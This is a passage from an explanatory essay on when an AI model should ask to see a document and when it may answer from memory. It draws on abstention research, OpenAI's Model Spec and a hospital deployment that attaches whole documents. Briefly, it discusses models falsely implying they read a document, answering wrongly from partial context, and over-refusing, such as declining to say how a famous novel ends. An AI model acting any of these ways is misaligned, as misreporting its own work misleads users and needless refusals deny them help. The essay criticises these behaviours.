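When a public dispute has shaped most of what people write about a document, a model relying on memory may have a high chance of misjudging the document but estimate that chance as low. Hundreds of articles that repeat the same complaint make the model very likely to repeat it too, and a confidence score based on that likelihood will be high even if the complaint is wrong. A large amount of writing about a book is a good reason to be confident about its plot, but a poor reason to be confident in a claim that most of the writers took from each other.

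Finally, a model should be more insistent on seeing the source when a mistake would hurt someone, especially someone other than the user. Officials saved time by using short descriptions to choose which humanities grants to cancel, but it was the scholars who lost the money. In such cases, L will be far too small if it counts only the user's losses.

Asking for the document doesn't help when the answer is somewhere else. If the user needs to know whether a journal has retracted a paper, for example, a model that reads the paper's original text is about as likely to be wrong as one that relies on memory.

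### Does the supplied text suffice?

A user asked for a document may supply only part of it, and the model then has to decide whether that part is enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient on its own to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

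This definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a program can apply it while a system is in use. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

However, context can meet this definition and still support a wrong answer. Suppose the dental clinics' manager pastes in only clause 14, which limits liability to a year's fees. The clause supports a plausible answer about how much the clinics can recover, so it would count as sufficient context unless it mentions exceptions. A sufficiency check can show that an excerpt leaves a question open, but it can't detect a contradicting schedule that the excerpt never mentions. For contracts, the model should also check whether it has the whole document.

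Supplying some text can also make models less cautious. Without search results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all of them. With search results, these rates fell to 52% and 18.6%. GPT-4o's rate barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the search results answered some of the questions. But the models also often gave wrong answers when the results didn't contain enough information. These models are from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

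Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would still be a mistake. Leading models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context, mostly from what they had learned in training, though some correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate to decide when it should answer. Among the questions the models answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10%.

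### Training and thresholds for abstention

The idea of letting a program decline is much older than language models. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces it to selective classification, in which a program sorts items into categories but may reject an item that it is unsure about. Researchers describe such a program with two numbers:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

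This version of selective risk treats all errors as equally serious. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which applies selective classification to scientific claims, also allows some errors to count more than others. That is closer to the decision about a contract, where wrongly telling a client to accept a low offer may do far more harm than wrongly telling them to check the schedules.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes two main ways language models can abstain. In selective answering, the model writes an answer and a separate program withholds it if the estimated confidence is below a threshold. In abstention training, the model learns when to decline. This training has shown promise in reducing hallucination, but each trained model has a single built-in rate of answering.

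A model shouldn't use one fixed error rate to decide when to ask for the source, because the acceptable risk depends on the stakes. With a 20% chance of being wrong, it should answer in a casual chat but ask for the text when the question is about a contract. With selective answering, a developer can set a strict threshold for a legal service and a loose one for a reading group. A general chatbot would have to adjust the threshold for each question, so it would need to estimate the stakes as well as its own confidence.

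*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) concentrates on the evidence. The method trains a model on the same question with different levels of supporting context. Below the level at which the evidence suffices, the model learns to abstain, and above it, to answer. A score compares the two options:

s = log P(start of the answer) − log P(abstain)

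A positive score means the model assigns the answer a higher probability than abstaining. This approach suits questions about a private contract, where the answer should depend entirely on the text supplied. But a model trained the same way might refuse to say how *Pride and Prejudice* ends if the novel isn't attached.

An earlier method, in *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024), estimates how relevant the model's memory and the supplied text are to the question, favours the more relevant one, and guides the model to abstain if neither is useful. It requires no further training. The researchers concede that simply declining isn't very user-friendly and suggest that future systems explain why they abstain. If the reason is a missing document, the model can also ask for it, because the user may be able to supply it.

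### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user, which is close to the rule above. Models should first try to fill gaps from the context or from trusted outside sources, and ask only if they are still uncertain. Unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear, they should attempt the task and say what further information would help.

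Most of OpenAI's examples concern unclear requests, such as a question about colleges in "Rochester" that doesn't specify the state. But two involve evidence that the model can't read. In one, a user holds a printed page up to the camera and glare hides the text. The model should ask the user to adjust the page or read it aloud. In the other, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the model to say that it can't make out the label and ask for the medication's name, rather than guess that it looks like ibuprofen or just say "I can't answer that".

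A model can often rely on memory for text that appears in many places. An MD5 hash, for example, is a string of 32 characters that a program calculates from text, and changing one letter changes the whole string. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may give it from memory. The model hasn't memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool to calculate it. Similarly, a model might quote the first line of a famous novel from memory but should ask to see a contract before quoting clause 14.

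OpenAI considers it a minor flaw for a model to say "If I remember correctly" before giving a correct hash, because the hedge is unnecessary. But it accepts an answer in which the model recommends using a tool, then says it recalls this hash because it is widespread on the web. A model can therefore say it is working from memory without sounding doubtful. When the question is about a document, it helps the user to know whether the answer comes from the text or from memory, even when the model is confident.

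OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so it isn't enough to determine when a model should risk an answer. Suppose a confident answer has an 80% chance of being right, a right answer is worth 1 and no answer is worth 0. If a wrong answer is worth −2, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average, so the model should answer. If a wrong answer is worth −10, answering is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 on average, so the model should abstain. Both sets of values fit the ranking. OpenAI does add that high stakes call for more caution and more explicit expressions of uncertainty.

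OpenAI requires models to be open about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially where a user might find the facts surprising or consequential. Opening a file is an action, and most users would be surprised to learn that a model had reviewed their contract without opening it. A model would therefore break the rule if it falsely claimed to have read a document or wrote a review that implied it had. The passage on lying gives no example of a model claiming to have read something.

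OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "What does clause 14 say?" contains such a premise if no contract is attached. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values in October. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

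These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company as saying that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI has developed to measure how well models follow it.

### The whole attachment or none of it

An application can prevent some of these problems before the model has to judge anything. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito et al., 2026) describes a system that Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has used since 14 September 2026. It runs the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on a single server inside the hospital's closed network, so that patient data stay in the building.

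When a staff member attaches a document, the software puts the full text into the model's context, or none of it if it doesn't fit. The software never summarises an attachment or selects passages by search. The developers chose this so the model wouldn't answer as if it had read a whole document when it had read only part of it.

If an attachment is too long, the model can open it in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where it can run programs to split the file or extract data. It can also have a sub-agent read the file and report its conclusion, but only for administrators and certain groups of staff. A scanned page contains no text to extract, so the model reads it as an image. For forms, it is instructed not to replace unclear numbers or dates with plausible values.

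The hospital's rule would have helped at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where the model saw only the opening pages of contracts. Under that rule, the model would have seen either the whole contract or an obvious gap.

Requiring a model to open the source doesn't ensure that it reads everything. A model that opens a long file in the sandbox may extract only the parts it expects to need. If a sub-agent reads the file instead, the conclusion it reports may leave out an exception. Even when the full text fits in the context window, the model may overlook a passage in the middle. The system records which tools the model used, so somebody can check afterwards what it opened.

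In their main experiment, Enda and colleagues asked the model 180 questions about the hospital's manuals, fee schedules and clinical guidelines, which it searches separately from attachments. It scored 10.7% without documents, 81.3% with the ten best passages from a single search, and 97.2% when it could search and read for itself. The researchers didn't test the attachment rule against a system that passes on excerpts.

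The difference between the last two figures came mostly from questions that required filtering or counting, such as finding every category that meets a condition. On these, the model scored 16.7% with the ten passages and 87.8% when it could choose what to read. Even when the passages included part of every document it needed, it answered correctly only 12 of 32 times. This is good evidence that excerpts are inadequate for such questions, and indirectly supports the attachment rule. However, the development team wrote the questions, and the comparison used a simple, untuned search. Enda also founded and partly owns the company that helped develop the software.

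Without documents, the model got nearly all its correct answers on questions about information that the collection didn't contain. It scored 100% on these by replying that the information was unavailable. A system that declined every question would have done equally well on them, so the score doesn't show that the model could tell which questions had answers.

### Objections to asking

A model that keeps asking for documents would be tiresome, and users might start to ignore its requests even when they matter. OpenAI makes a similar point about trivial questions wasting people's time. The rule avoids this problem because, with the figures above, the model would answer every casual question without asking for a document. When a request is justified, the model can make it less of a burden by also giving a provisional answer and saying exactly what it needs. Asking for "the limitation clause,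 the definitions and any schedule that mentions liability" takes the manager less time than asking for every document about the dispute, though asking for the full contract is safer.

Many texts are also paywalled or confidential, which adds to c. If a research paper costs $40 and would reduce the chance of error by 0.15, it is worth buying when a mistake would cost more than about $267. That could easily be true for a doctor choosing a treatment but not for a student curious about a headline. If a confidentiality agreement forbids uploading a contract, the user can search it for the relevant terms or use a system like the hospital's, which keeps documents inside its own network. If the model can't get the text, it can still describe the document's reputation or give a conditional verdict.

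A harder objection to answer is that people also judge documents they haven't read, so it might seem unfair to hold a model to a stricter standard. People recommend books they know from reviews, and researchers cite papers after reading only the abstract. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that the experts in Britain's research assessment do something similar outside their specialisms. At Mason City, staff used review sites to check most of ChatGPT's answers.

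For casual recommendations, models should be held to the same standard as people. A friend who says "I haven't read it, but everyone loves it" is being honest and useful, and a model can say much the same. We expect more of people when the stakes are higher. We expect a lawyer to read a contract before advising on it and a critic to read a novel before reviewing it, and we would object if either only pretended to have read it.

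We also have reason to expect more of a model than of a person in some cases. People usually know whether they have read a book, and a listener can ask them, but a model has no reliable record of what it trained on. A popular model may also repeat the same mistake to thousands of users, whereas librarians who rely on hearsay will have heard different things, so their mistakes will tend to differ.

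The strongest reason is that a model can read so quickly when the text is at hand. A person may need ten hours for a long novel, so they have good reason to rely on reviews. On the Hokkaido server, Kimi K2.6 began to answer 41.6 seconds after receiving an input of 245,891 tokens, well over the average length of the 150 novels that Hicke and colleagues measured.
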